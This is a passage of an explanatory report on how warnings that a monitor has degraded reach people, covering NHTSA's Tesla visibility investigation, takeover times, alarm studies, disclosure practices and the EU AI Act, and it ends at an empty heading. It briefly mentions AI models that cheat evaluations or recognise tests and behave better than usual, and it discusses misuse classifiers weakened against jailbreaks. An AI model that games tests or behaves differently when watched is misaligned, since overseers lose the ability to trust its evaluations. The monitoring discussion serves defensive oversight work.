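The status record for long messages appears three minutes after the second monitor fails, but it has no effect until a person or program acts on it. In aviation, the "time to alert" ends when the user's equipment gives the warning. The user still has to notice, understand and act on it, and harm can continue in the meantime. The US road-safety regulator is investigating whether Tesla's cars warn drivers early enough to respond when the cameras can't see.

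### Tesla's degradation detection

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Tesla's driver-assistance system. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. In mid-2021, Tesla began to stop using radar and rely on cameras alone. Glare, fog and dust can blind a camera, so Tesla developed a degradation detection system. This software is meant to recognise poor visibility and give the driver a warning, which is a kind of reduced-confidence status.

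The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened its investigation in October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. At first, NHTSA suspected that the system failed to "react appropriately" to poor visibility. By March 2026, investigators were describing the suspected defect as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver.

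NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary stage, lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These failures would be expected if the driving software and the software that checks for impaired visibility rely on the same impaired cameras.

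Tesla began work on an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It would apparently have made no difference in the other six.

Nine crashes can't show how often the warning works, because if an alert came in time and the driver braked, there was no crash to report. Some crashes may also be missing from the count, since Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that kept it from identifying them consistently. Investigators have since asked for the detector's true and false positives and negatives, which would give its sensitivity on Tesla's test data.

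On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles and added six more incidents. Its concerns apply to both the original detector and Tesla's later update. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the agency must complete this step before a recall. The allegations are still under investigation, and the agency hasn't concluded that the cars have a defect.

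### Tesla's position

Little of Tesla's side is public. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found 55 documents on the investigation's web page, nearly all fully redacted or requests from Tesla for redaction.

Tesla's manuals put the responsibility on the driver. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* warns that rain, snow, direct sun and fog can "significantly degrade performance" and tells drivers to stay alert at all times. *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings* adds that bright light can interfere with the cameras. On this view, an attentive driver can see the fog and doesn't need an alert.

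A driver can see fog without knowing whether the software can cope with it. In glare, a driver using a sun visor may see the road well while a camera picks up very little. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter that the agency sent to Tesla on 2 July, suggests that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they needed to intervene.

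Tesla has also said publicly that a new way of processing camera data, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the loss of performance in glare. When the agency upgraded the case, it didn't know when Tesla had deployed the change or which cars had it. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes messages in which Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, defended the removal of radar. He argued that ordinary radar adds more noise than information, but conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone.

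The agency has asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Electrek infers from the title that Tesla knew radar would catch what cameras miss. That may be right, but a title is weak evidence, and the document isn't public.

Tesla also defends FSD more broadly by citing its crash rate. According to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), Tesla reports 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD in use, compared with about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features on. These figures are averages over all conditions, so they could be good even if FSD had a serious weakness in fog, just as the example classifier's average is good despite its weakness on long messages.

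### The intervals that investigators asked for

The letter of July 2026 divides the warning into stages that any operator of a monitor could measure. For each kind of poor visibility that makes FSD hand over control, NHTSA asks Tesla how long these stages take:

- from the moment an obstruction to visibility comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the system decides whether to stay engaged
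- from first detection until any alert to the driver
- from the alert until the system disengages

It also examines which conditions the system can't recognise at all. Delay can't be measured for those conditions, and a table of average delays that left them out would make the detector look faster than it is.

For each crash, Tesla must report the time between the last visibility alert and the impact, and classify the alerts as visual, visual with sound, or "non-driver facing". A non-driver-facing alert might help an engineer months later, but it doesn't warn the driver. Similarly, an AI operator would be wrong to count every entry in an internal log as a warning.

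In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers. It also asks what Tesla did to reduce false detections and the unnecessary braking they cause, and how those steps affected the number of real cases missed. A quieter alert may be justified, since drivers who hear a chime every time they drive into low sun may start to ignore it. It isn't publicly known whether Tesla had such a reason or tested the change.

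Public claims about a system can also affect how drivers respond to its warnings. The letter lists 15 public statements, including Tesla's claim that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks Tesla whether each implies more capability than the system has. A driver who believes the whiteout claim has less reason to worry about a yellow message in fog.

Tesla's answers to NHTSA's 24 questions were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on alert design and the time between the last alert and each crash. Answers about the four intervals and the missing chime were still due in August. The timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after another Tesla crash on 13 October, still lists the March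 upgrade as the latest step in the visibility investigation.

### A time budget at 30 metres per second

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car covers the length of a football pitch in about three and a half seconds. The distance it needs to stop after its cameras lose sight of the road is

distance = *v* × (*t*_detect + *t*_alert + *t*_takeover) + *v*² ÷ 2*a*,

where *v* is the speed, the three times are the delays before the driver acts, and *a* is the deceleration once the driver brakes.

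*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, defines takeover time as the time from the request to take over, or from the hazard itself if there was no request, to the driver's first action. The average across experiments was about 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers were slower if they were holding a phone or looking at something other than the road.

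People also take longer to respond when nothing seems urgent. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds.

The table below combines the 2.7-second average response and a slower 6-second response with invented figures for the car's own delays. It assumes firm braking at 6 m/s².

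| Stage | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Poor visibility to recognition | 0.5 s, 15 m | 3 s, 90 m |
| Recognition to alert | 0.5 s, 15 m | 1 s, 30 m |
| Alert to driver's first action | 2.7 s, 81 m | 6 s, 180 m |
| Braking to a stop | 5 s, 75 m | 5 s, 75 m |
| Total | 8.7 s, 186 m | 15 s, 375 m |

Suppose the alert sounds 150 metres before a stopped car. The average driver needs 156 metres to stop, 81 to react and 75 to brake, and so hits the car at about 31 km/h. A driver who takes one second longer to react hits it at about 75 km/h, because travelling another 30 metres before braking leaves less room to slow down. If the alert sounds two seconds before impact, the average driver hasn't touched the controls when the cars collide.

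The 2.7 seconds may be optimistic for real roads. Most of these experiments took place in simulators, where people know that researchers are watching and that something is likely to happen. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Someone who hasn't had an alert for months lacks that practice. But a driver who is watching the road, as Tesla requires, may brake before any alert.

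The car can check whether the driver is watching, but that check can fail too. According to Tesla's manual, as reported by Digital Trends, the camera-based driver monitoring won't activate in poor light, or if sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Low sun can blind the forward cameras and also leads people to put on sunglasses, so it could weaken both safeguards at once.

Slowing down helps more than a slightly faster alert. At 20 m/s, the average driver needs 54 metres to respond and 33 to brake, or 87 metres in total instead of 156. A car that slows down at the first signs of poor visibility therefore gives the driver more time, even if those signs turn out to be wrong. This is probably why NHTSA asks about any braking or steering before FSD disengages.

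### A time budget for an AI operator

The same applies to the example classifier. To keep additional misses to 10, its operator allowed just under seven hours for the warning. But users aren't protected until the fallback starts, so a cautious operator would require the fallback to start within that time.

With 240 planted test cases a day, collecting the evidence can take six hours. That leaves 51 minutes to publish the status, reach someone and switch on the fallback. If the warning arrives at midnight and an engineer reads it at eight in the morning, the classifier will miss about 12 more harmful messages in the meantime, which is more than the whole allowance.

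The operator could pay for someone to be on call, or it could plant 1,440 cases a day. Planting that many would cut the time needed to gather evidence to one hour and leave nearly six hours for the response. The software could also start the fallback by itself, without waiting for a person. Someone could then decide whether to keep the fallback in place.

For agents, an automatic response may be the only one fast enough. An agent that runs a command every five seconds will run 180 commands in the 15 minutes it takes a reviewer to open a laptop. If the agent's monitor becomes unavailable, the software should pause the agent before notifying the reviewer.

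### Experiments with confidence displays

Even a timely warning is useless if it doesn't change what people do. The best-known experiment on this involved ice on aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can both cause a stall, but the recoveries are nearly opposite, so a pilot who misjudges where the ice is can make things worse.

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 instructor pilots a computer aid that detected icing and helped them respond to it. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

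Pilots who saw the aid's updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and were better at judging the aid's accuracy. A pilot can't judge from an overall accuracy figure whether to trust the aid on a particular approach.

A driving experiment is even closer to the Tesla case. *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving* (Helldin, Falkman and colleagues, 2013) tested 59 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself through snow. One group saw a continuous display of how well the car could cope. On average, these drivers took control faster when they needed to, trusted the car less, and spent more time looking away from the road. The researchers treat the time looking away as a benefit, because the drivers could do other things without reducing safety.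 It would be a risk if the system behind the display failed to detect the snow, as NHTSA suspects Tesla's detector of failing to detect fog.

Better-informed trust doesn't always lead to better decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict whether someone's income was above a certain level, with help from an AI model. When people saw the model's confidence, they relied on it more when that confidence was high and less when it was low, but their decisions were no more accurate overall. One reason is that the same cases tended to be hard for both people and the model, so rejecting the model's advice didn't help much.

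An operator should take that null result seriously when choosing a fallback. If a classifier is weak on long messages because the harmful part is hard to find, a tired reviewer may miss it too, in which case the status would only send the messages from one weak check to another.

### When an AI system expresses doubt in words

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how people react when a language model expresses uncertainty in words. They had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When it expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. Small differences in phrasing can evidently matter, so an operator should test the wording of a warning on the people who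 will receive it.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared models' accuracy with people's estimates of it and found that the estimates were too high. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to match the models' internal confidence, people were better at judging which answers to believe.

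In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) report a randomised experiment in which people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the confidence that an AI system displayed. The effect could last after the system stopped giving advice, but it was weaker when people were told immediately whether their decisions were correct. This is a good reason for an operator who audits cleared messages to hide the classifier's score until the reviewer has made a judgement, especially since reviewers rarely learn whether they were right.

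All of these experiments concern doubt about advice people can see. A reduced-confidence status warns of problems the monitor may have failed to report, and none of the experiments tested whether people look for such problems. The pilots' aircraft also shook or stalled when the advice was wrong, whereas a classifier's operator gets no such reminder. The benefits may therefore be smaller for AI monitors than for cockpits, which is another reason to attach an automatic fallback to the status.

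### Graded alarms and false alarms

A graded alarm shows how likely a problem is instead of just sounding or staying silent. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested two versions in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, one with colours and one with synthetic speech. Participants did a tracking task while deciding whether a set of four numbers contained a signal. The graded alarms helped them divide their attention between the two tasks, and the extra information didn't necessarily add to their mental load.

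Such a display can separate "drop everything" from "look when you can". That is useful for someone with several monitors to watch.

False alarms are the main reason people stop responding. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, responding to roughly a quarter of all alarms when a quarter were true.

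A status can easily fall to that level. Suppose the example classifier drops below its minimum sensitivity on one day in 100, and its daily test always detects this but also gives a false warning on 3% of the other days. Over 10,000 days, the test will give 100 true warnings and 297 false ones, so only about 25% will be true. If staff respond to a random quarter of the warnings, they will ignore about three out of four real losses of sensitivity.

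Planting more test cases could reduce false warnings to 0.3% of days, which would raise the share of warnings that are true to 77%. Raising the threshold for a warning without collecting more evidence would also reduce the number of warnings, but it would delay or miss some of the real ones. Investigators are asking Tesla about the same trade-off.

False alarms can hurt performance more than missed problems do. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had 32 students track a target while watching gauges with help from an imperfect warning system. They measured compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which is carrying on with other work when it is silent. Missed problems seemed to reduce only reliance, while false alarms reduced both and hurt overall performance more.

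People don't always ignore a system with many false alarms. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed 495 warnings of possible mid-air conflicts from real air traffic control, about 45% of which were false. It found no evidence that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored true ones or responded to them more slowly. In many cases, the controllers had changed an aircraft's course before the alert.

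The likely difference is that controllers can see the aircraft for themselves. They don't depend on alerts to learn about a conflict, and they can tell within seconds whether an alert is false. An operator who gets a warning about 98,941 cleared messages can't check them at a glance. The students in the laboratory, who had only partial information and another task to do, are probably a better guide to how that operator will behave.

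### Making a warning usable

A person who is looking elsewhere won't see a colour change. In the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, drivers took over faster after a sound or a vibration than after a purely visual request. This suggests that removing a chime would tend to slow their response, unless it had sounded so often that they had learned to ignore it. For an AI monitor, a yellow square on a dashboard may be enough to show that a set of test cases is old, but if a classifier stops working and it is the only barrier to dangerous chemistry advice, the alert should ring someone's phone.

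The warning should also give the next step, though this can hurt performance if the warning is wrong. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested an earlier icing aid in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*. Nine pilots flew with no aid, nine with a display that described the icing, and nine with a display that gave commands. Accurate information from either display helped. When the information was inaccurate, pilots did worse than with no aid, especially with the command display.

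An operator can reduce this risk by linking the status to actions that do little harm if it is wrong. For example, sending long messages to the second monitor uses only some computing time if the warning is false. Deleting everything cleared since 14:02 could destroy thousands of harmless messages, so the software should describe the evidence and let a person decide. In a car, slowing down is usually the safer instruction, although braking suddenly on a motorway is also dangerous.

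Operators can measure how people respond by running drills. They send a practice warning through the normal route and record when someone acknowledges it, when the fallback starts and whether it was the right one. Staff should know that drills happen, and the software should identify each drill once it is over so that they don't mistake it for another false alarm. Some drills should be at night and at weekends, when the delay is likely to be longest.

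A few fast drills don't show that people will reliably respond in time. If one response in five takes longer than an hour, there is still an 11% chance that ten drills will all finish within the hour. With 30 drills, the chance falls to about 0.1%. The time budget should then use the slow responses instead of the average, since a budget based on the average driver gives too little time to anyone who takes a second longer.

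## Deciding who is told

So far, the warnings have gone to the operator's own staff. Others rely on the monitor too, including businesses that build products on the service and the people who use those products. If they know that the monitor is missing problems, they can take precautions, but attackers might use the same notice to time their attacks.

### Arguments for and against publication

The best reason to publish a reduced-confidence status is that readers can act on it. A business whose users upload documents could switch on a second check, hold the uploads or have someone read them. Without a warning that the classifier has become weak on long messages, the business will keep treating cleared documents as safe.

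Publishing a system's status also makes outages harder to hide, because outsiders can compare it with their own experience. The US government page *GPS Service Outages & Status Reports* lets people look up the state of the satellites and report problems. If many people reported a fault on a day when the official status was normal, someone could investigate whether the reports or the status was wrong.

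Attackers are the main reason to be careful about who is told. Someone whose requests for malware have been blocked may well try again after learning that the classifier is weak. Frequent notices also lose their effect, just as the students ignored most alarms when most were false.

Companies may also object on commercial grounds, because one that publishes 12 outages a year looks worse than a rival that has 30 and publishes none. This is an argument for a common reporting rule, since the disadvantage disappears if every competitor has to report on the same terms. Until there is such a rule, a company can publish how often it tests its monitors, because a rival's claim of "no outages" means little if the rival rarely checks for them.

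### A calculation of expected harm

Suppose 44 harmful long messages arrive each day and the example classifier misses 40% of them, or 17.6. The operator has no second monitor ready, so it publishes a notice. Customers who handle half of the long messages respond by adding checks that stop 90% of what the classifier misses. As a result of the notice, these checks stop 17.6 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 7.9, of the missed messages each day.

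Attackers also read the notice, and they send 12 additional harmful long messages a day. The classifier misses 4.8 of these and the customers' checks stop 45% of those, so 2.6 get through. On balance, publishing the notice prevents 5.3 misses a day.

More generally, publication reduces the number of misses if

*N* × *p* > *A* × (1 − *p*),

where *N* is the number of harmful long messages that would arrive anyway, *A* is the number that attackers add because of the notice, and *p* is the share of the classifier's misses that customers stop (here 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45). The classifier's miss rate would appear on both sides, so it cancels out.

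| Case | Traffic whose handlers respond | Harmful messages added | Misses prevented | Misses added | Net effect per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 50% | 12 | 7.9 | 2.6 | 5.3 fewer |
| Few customers respond | 10% | 12 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 2.8 more |
| Many attackers respond | 50% | 70 | 7.9 | 15.4 | 7.5 more |
| Only customers receive the notice | 50% | 1 | 7.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 fewer |

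Whether publishing notices is worthwhile depends heavily on whether customers can act on them. If half of the traffic is protected, attackers would have to add more than 36 harmful messages a day to make publication a mistake, but about four would be enough if only a tenth is protected. If customers have no second check and can't pause their service, the operator should therefore help them get a second check before it starts publishing notices.

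In these figures, every miss counts as equally harmful, but someone who watches status pages for an opening is probably more determined than the average attacker. Under the starting assumptions, publication does more harm than good if each miss it adds is more than three times as harmful as each miss it prevents. That seems unlikely for spam but quite possible for chemical weapons.

Who is told should also depend on whether attackers would have found the weakness anyway. Anyone who can send messages can experiment, so some attackers probably already know about a weakness that has lasted for months, but they are much less likely to know about a fault that began an hour ago.

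### Public notices of satellite outages

Satellite navigation comes close to full publication of its outages. The U.S. Coast Guard Navigation Center's *NANU Abbreviations and Descriptions* explains the notices that GPS users receive about satellite outages. Users receive them 72 hours before planned maintenance and also for unscheduled outages. The service's formal commitment, listed in *GPS Performance*, is at least 48 hours' notice of a scheduled event.

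The center's *NANU Template/Examples* shows a short notice with fields for the satellite's number, the type of event, the times when the satellite becomes unusable and returns to service, and a telephone number for questions. A pilot can use the notice to check whether enough satellites will remain for the planned approach.

The US government also announces tests that deliberately interfere with GPS signals. The FAA's *GPS Interference Testing Stennis Space Center, MS 08* (2026) gave the place and dates of a test in Mississippi, with further notices to pilots due at least 72 hours ahead. AVweb's *GPS Interference Notam For Southwest* describes an earlier test centred on China Lake, California, that could disrupt GPS within 253 nautical miles (about 470 kilometres). The notice gave the area and hours but didn't describe what the military was testing.

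Pilots need to know where and when GPS might fail, but not why. An AI operator can likewise ask customers to hold uploaded files without describing the messages that get past the classifier.

Openness probably does little harm here because few attackers can exploit knowing that one satellite will be down on a given day. Many pilots and ships' crews, however, can plan around the outage. In the calculation above, *A* would be close to zero for the satellite, but it could be large for a misuse classifier.

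Publishing a status doesn't help if the recipient's equipment doesn't use it. In 2014, many people reported that their GPS devices kept losing service. The U.S. Coast Guard Navigation Center's *Known Problem With Certain GPS Devices* (2014) traced the problem to receivers that didn't check the health status that every satellite broadcasts. The satellites were working as designed. An AI operator should therefore publish its status in a form that customers' software can read, and include customers in its drills to find out whether their software responds.

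### Secret results of airport tests

Airport screening is at the other extreme. The inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security runs covert tests of passenger checkpoints operated by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is part of the department. In *TSA*, Roth (2015), the inspector general at the time, told Congress that TSA classifies the results as Secret, along with any trends, comparisons and specific vulnerabilities, and that he considered this justified. The department and the congressional committee received the full report.

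Roth could say in public that his auditors had tested eight airports and that the results were "disappointing and troubling" and consistent across all of them. The failures involved technology, procedures and human error.

The public already had a number by then. Five months earlier, Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) had reported for ABC News, in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, that screeners failed 67 of 70 tests. This unofficial figure came from officials briefed on the inspector general's findings and apparently refers to the same round of tests. If it is right, screeners caught 4% of the items, and even allowing for chance, the true share was probably below 11%.

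The leak also revealed a method. In one test, a screener patted down an undercover agent and missed a fake explosive taped to his back. The classification was supposed to keep such details from attackers, and this one reached the public without the information needed to interpret it. Roth testified that his auditors had no special knowledge or training, so the testers' skill could not be the main explanation for the 67 failures. Readers of the news report might have thought it was, because the report recalled that a former head of TSA had described an earlier group of testers as "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit.

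*‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* (Smith, 2017) describes another leak to ABC News, about a classified round of tests held two years later. An operator that keeps its monitors' results secret should expect some of them to leak and should have an accurate public summary ready.

Such a summary can include criticism without the sensitive figures. GAO (2019) is the public version of a classified US Government Accountability Office report on TSA's covert testing. It leaves out the test results and details of screening procedures but still warns that TSA can't ensure efficient progress in fixing vulnerabilities unless it changes how it works. Roth's testimony similarly disclosed that TSA had spent over $550 million on checked-baggage screening between two rounds of tests without improving it.

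This kind of secrecy is tolerable only if someone independent sees everything. Roth objected to a Justice Department memorandum that, in his view, would let the agencies under audit decide which records to hand over. He called this "an inherent conflict of interest". An AI company that chooses which of its monitor's failures an auditor sees would have the same conflict.

### Deadlines for software vulnerabilities

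Security researchers have found a compromise between these extremes, which is to keep vulnerabilities secret only until a fixed date. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, reports each one to the company responsible and gives it 90 days to release a fix. If the company meets the deadline, Project Zero waits another 30 days for users to install the fix before publishing the details. Otherwise it publishes them at the deadline, which it may extend by 14 days if a fix is about to arrive. The deadline is 7 days for vulnerabilities that attackers are already using.

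Google Project Zero (2019), in a policy page it has since updated, explains why it stopped letting companies decide when vulnerabilities were published. Its researchers had worked that way for over a decade, during which many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Under the deadline policy, companies had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 vulnerabilities before publication as of July 2025. The difference is large, though these are the team's own figures and other things about the industry changed over the same period.

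The team argues that publishing the few unfixed vulnerabilities hardly helps attackers. A typical report covers one part of what an attack requires, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have found another way in.

This argument doesn't carry over well to AI monitors. A jailbreak is text, so someone with no technical skill may be able to copy and paste one that gets past a classifier. An operator should therefore keep working examples secret for longer than a software company would, especially if those examples might also work on other companies' monitors. But when the operator hosts the classifier, a fix takes effect for everyone at once, so the 30-day wait is necessary only if customers run their own copies.

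Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced its vulnerability reports within about a week of making them. Willis (2025), who introduced the change, was concerned about companies that build another company's software into their own products. These companies often don't learn that they need a fix until long after it exists. The announcement gives only the company that received the report, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, because Willis wants it to alert people without showing attackers how to exploit the vulnerability.

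Google Project Zero's public list, *Reporting Transparency*, reveals little. For example, one entry records a report to Apple about "macOS Frameworks" on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Willis admits that the policy may bring unwelcome attention to the only companies able to fix the problem. Schneier (2025) was also ambivalent about the policy in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*.

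Project Zero normally refuses to tell a few affected companies privately, because it found that doing so increased the risk of leaks, slowed fixes and led to inconsistent decisions about who was included. An operator that sends notices only to customers has the same problem, especially if anyone with a credit card can become a customer. It should write each notice assuming that some attackers will read it.

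### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse between early August and mid-September of that year. Users noticed that something was wrong, but Anthropic's own tests did not detect it. The faults affected the AI system rather than a safety monitor, but the evaluations that should have caught them were monitors in the sense used here.

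The first fault began on 5 August, when some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs, and the answers were worse. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made it much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests.

On 25 August, a faulty setting began to give high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. The answer to a question in English might have a Thai word in the middle. A day later, Anthropic replaced some of the code that chooses each token and removed an old workaround it thought was no longer necessary. The workaround had been hiding a bug that sometimes made a fast method for finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next.

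Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. And a fault in 0.8% of requests could have lowered average accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points.

About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Each message a person sent was another chance to be affected, and follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. A public account of an outage should therefore give the share of users affected as well as the share of requests.

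Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback, which made the faults harder to reproduce. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but the company didn't immediately connect the rise with that day's change in traffic.

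The earliest entry in the public incident report, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), is dated 9 September, 35 days after the first fault began. It listed two faults, both as resolved, and left out the one that produced stray characters. According to the detailed account published on 17 September, the fix for the misdirected requests didn't reach all of Anthropic's own platform until 16 September.

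The company didn't yet know the cause on 29 August, but it could have shown "unknown" that day, 11 days before the first entry, with a note that many users were reporting worse answers and that its tests hadn't confirmed a fault. Users could then have checked important work more carefully, and the notice would have given attackers very little. It might have been a false alarm, since complaints also rise for other reasons. An operator would therefore need a threshold for complaints, just as it does for planted test cases.

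The published details seem to have been well received. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was glad that Anthropic had explained the faults in such detail, though he thought its reputation for reliability had suffered. The faults themselves probably did most of that damage. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, which would serve much the same purpose as planted test cases.

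### A tiered scheme

These practices suggest giving different people different parts of the status record. For a monitor that guards against misuse, the scheme could look like this:

| Recipient | What they receive, and when | What the operator withholds | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff on duty | The full status record, immediately | Users' private messages; from reviewers, which cases are planted | Messages until an engineer needs them for a repair; planted cases until the reviewer has decided |
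| Affected customers | The status, start time, recommended action and time of the next update, as soon as staff receive them | Sensitivity figures, the exact limits of the weakness and examples that get through | Until tests confirm the repair; examples for as long as they work on any monitor the operator knows of |
| The public | Monthly totals, and a description of each fault after its repair or after 90 days, whichever comes first | Current outages and working examples | Outages until the repair or the 90-day deadline; examples as for customers |
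| Independent auditors | All records, whenever they ask | Nothing about the monitor or its tests | Not applicable |

For example, the staff's record of the second monitor's failure at 14:02 shows that the classifier alone caught 36 of 60 planted messages longer than 10,000 tokens. Customers could instead receive this notice: "Since 14:02 UTC, we have been unable to screen uploaded files to our usual standard. Please recheck files accepted since then. Next update by 14:35." This gives them enough information to act without revealing the length at which the classifier becomes weak or how often it fails.

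The notice still directs attackers to uploaded files. The operator can avoid most of that risk by starting the fallback first. Once the service refuses messages over 10,000 tokens, attackers can no longer use the opening, and the operator can tell everyone. If software starts the fallback, this should delay the notice by only seconds. If no fallback is available, the operator should notify customers anyway, unless it has good reason to think that attackers can use the notice and customers can't.

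The monthly totals should include the hours spent in each status, the number and length of outages, and the share of warnings that arrived within the time to alert. They should also include the number of planted test cases and the hours in "unknown", because without these two figures a company that never tested its monitor could report a month with no problems.

A deadline matters most for faults that are hard to repair. If the classifier is still weak on long messages after 90 days, the operator should publish that fact and how long the weakness has lasted, but not the messages that exploit it. It might ask the auditor for an extension when even a general description would be dangerous. Extensions should be rare, and the public should know how many there have been. Project Zero, for example, lists all 10 extensions it granted among 2,103 cases.

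Operators should tell the public immediately about faults that attackers can't exploit. A chatbot giving worse answers or a broken spam counter is more like a satellite outage in this respect.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act partly addresses this issue in four articles on high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone should get a loan. A classifier that screens ordinary chat messages probably wouldn't be high-risk on its own, though it could be part of a system that is.

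Article 13 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to supply instructions for use that include the accuracy users can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. For a monitor, that amounts to publishing its sensitivity and operating conditions. Article 15 requires the system to be appropriately accurate and to perform consistently throughout its life, and the provider must declare the accuracy figures in the instructions.

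Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to follow the instructions and monitor how the system operates. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, according to a written plan.

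Most of these duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation of July 2026 postponed Articles 13, 15 and 26. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are part of products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts or medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

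Article 72 applies from 2 August 2026, the general starting date, because it isn't on the list of postponed articles. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk are postponed, so Article 72 probably has little practical effect before December 2027. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plan, with an optional template for providers.

None of the four articles requires a provider to show the current status of a monitor. A provider could satisfy Article 13 with instructions that warn of weakness on long messages, without sending any signal when that weakness gets worse. The closest duty is in Article 20, also postponed, which requires a provider that has reason to think its system no longer complies to correct it immediately and inform deployers. That might cover a monitor that has fallen well below its declared accuracy, but the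 article sets no time limit in minutes or hours and doesn't require continuous testing. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, but it applies to actual harm, and a monitor can miss problems for weeks before anyone can connect it with harm.

Aviation has a rule on live status. ICAO requires satellite guidance to warn a pilot within six seconds on an LPV-200 approach. A business that needs a similar rule from an AI provider will have to write it into the contract, specifying the minimum sensitivity, the time to alert and the fallback that starts if no status arrives.

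## Reporting evaluations that no longer measure well

Customers and regulators also rely on the evaluation suites that developers and outside testers run before a model's release. Like live classifiers, these suites can lose their value. The tasks may become too easy, or the model may find a way to cheat or recognise the test and behave better than usual. In 2026, several testers had to tell readers that a suite had stopped giving reliable results, and some did it much better than others.

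### The 50% time horizon

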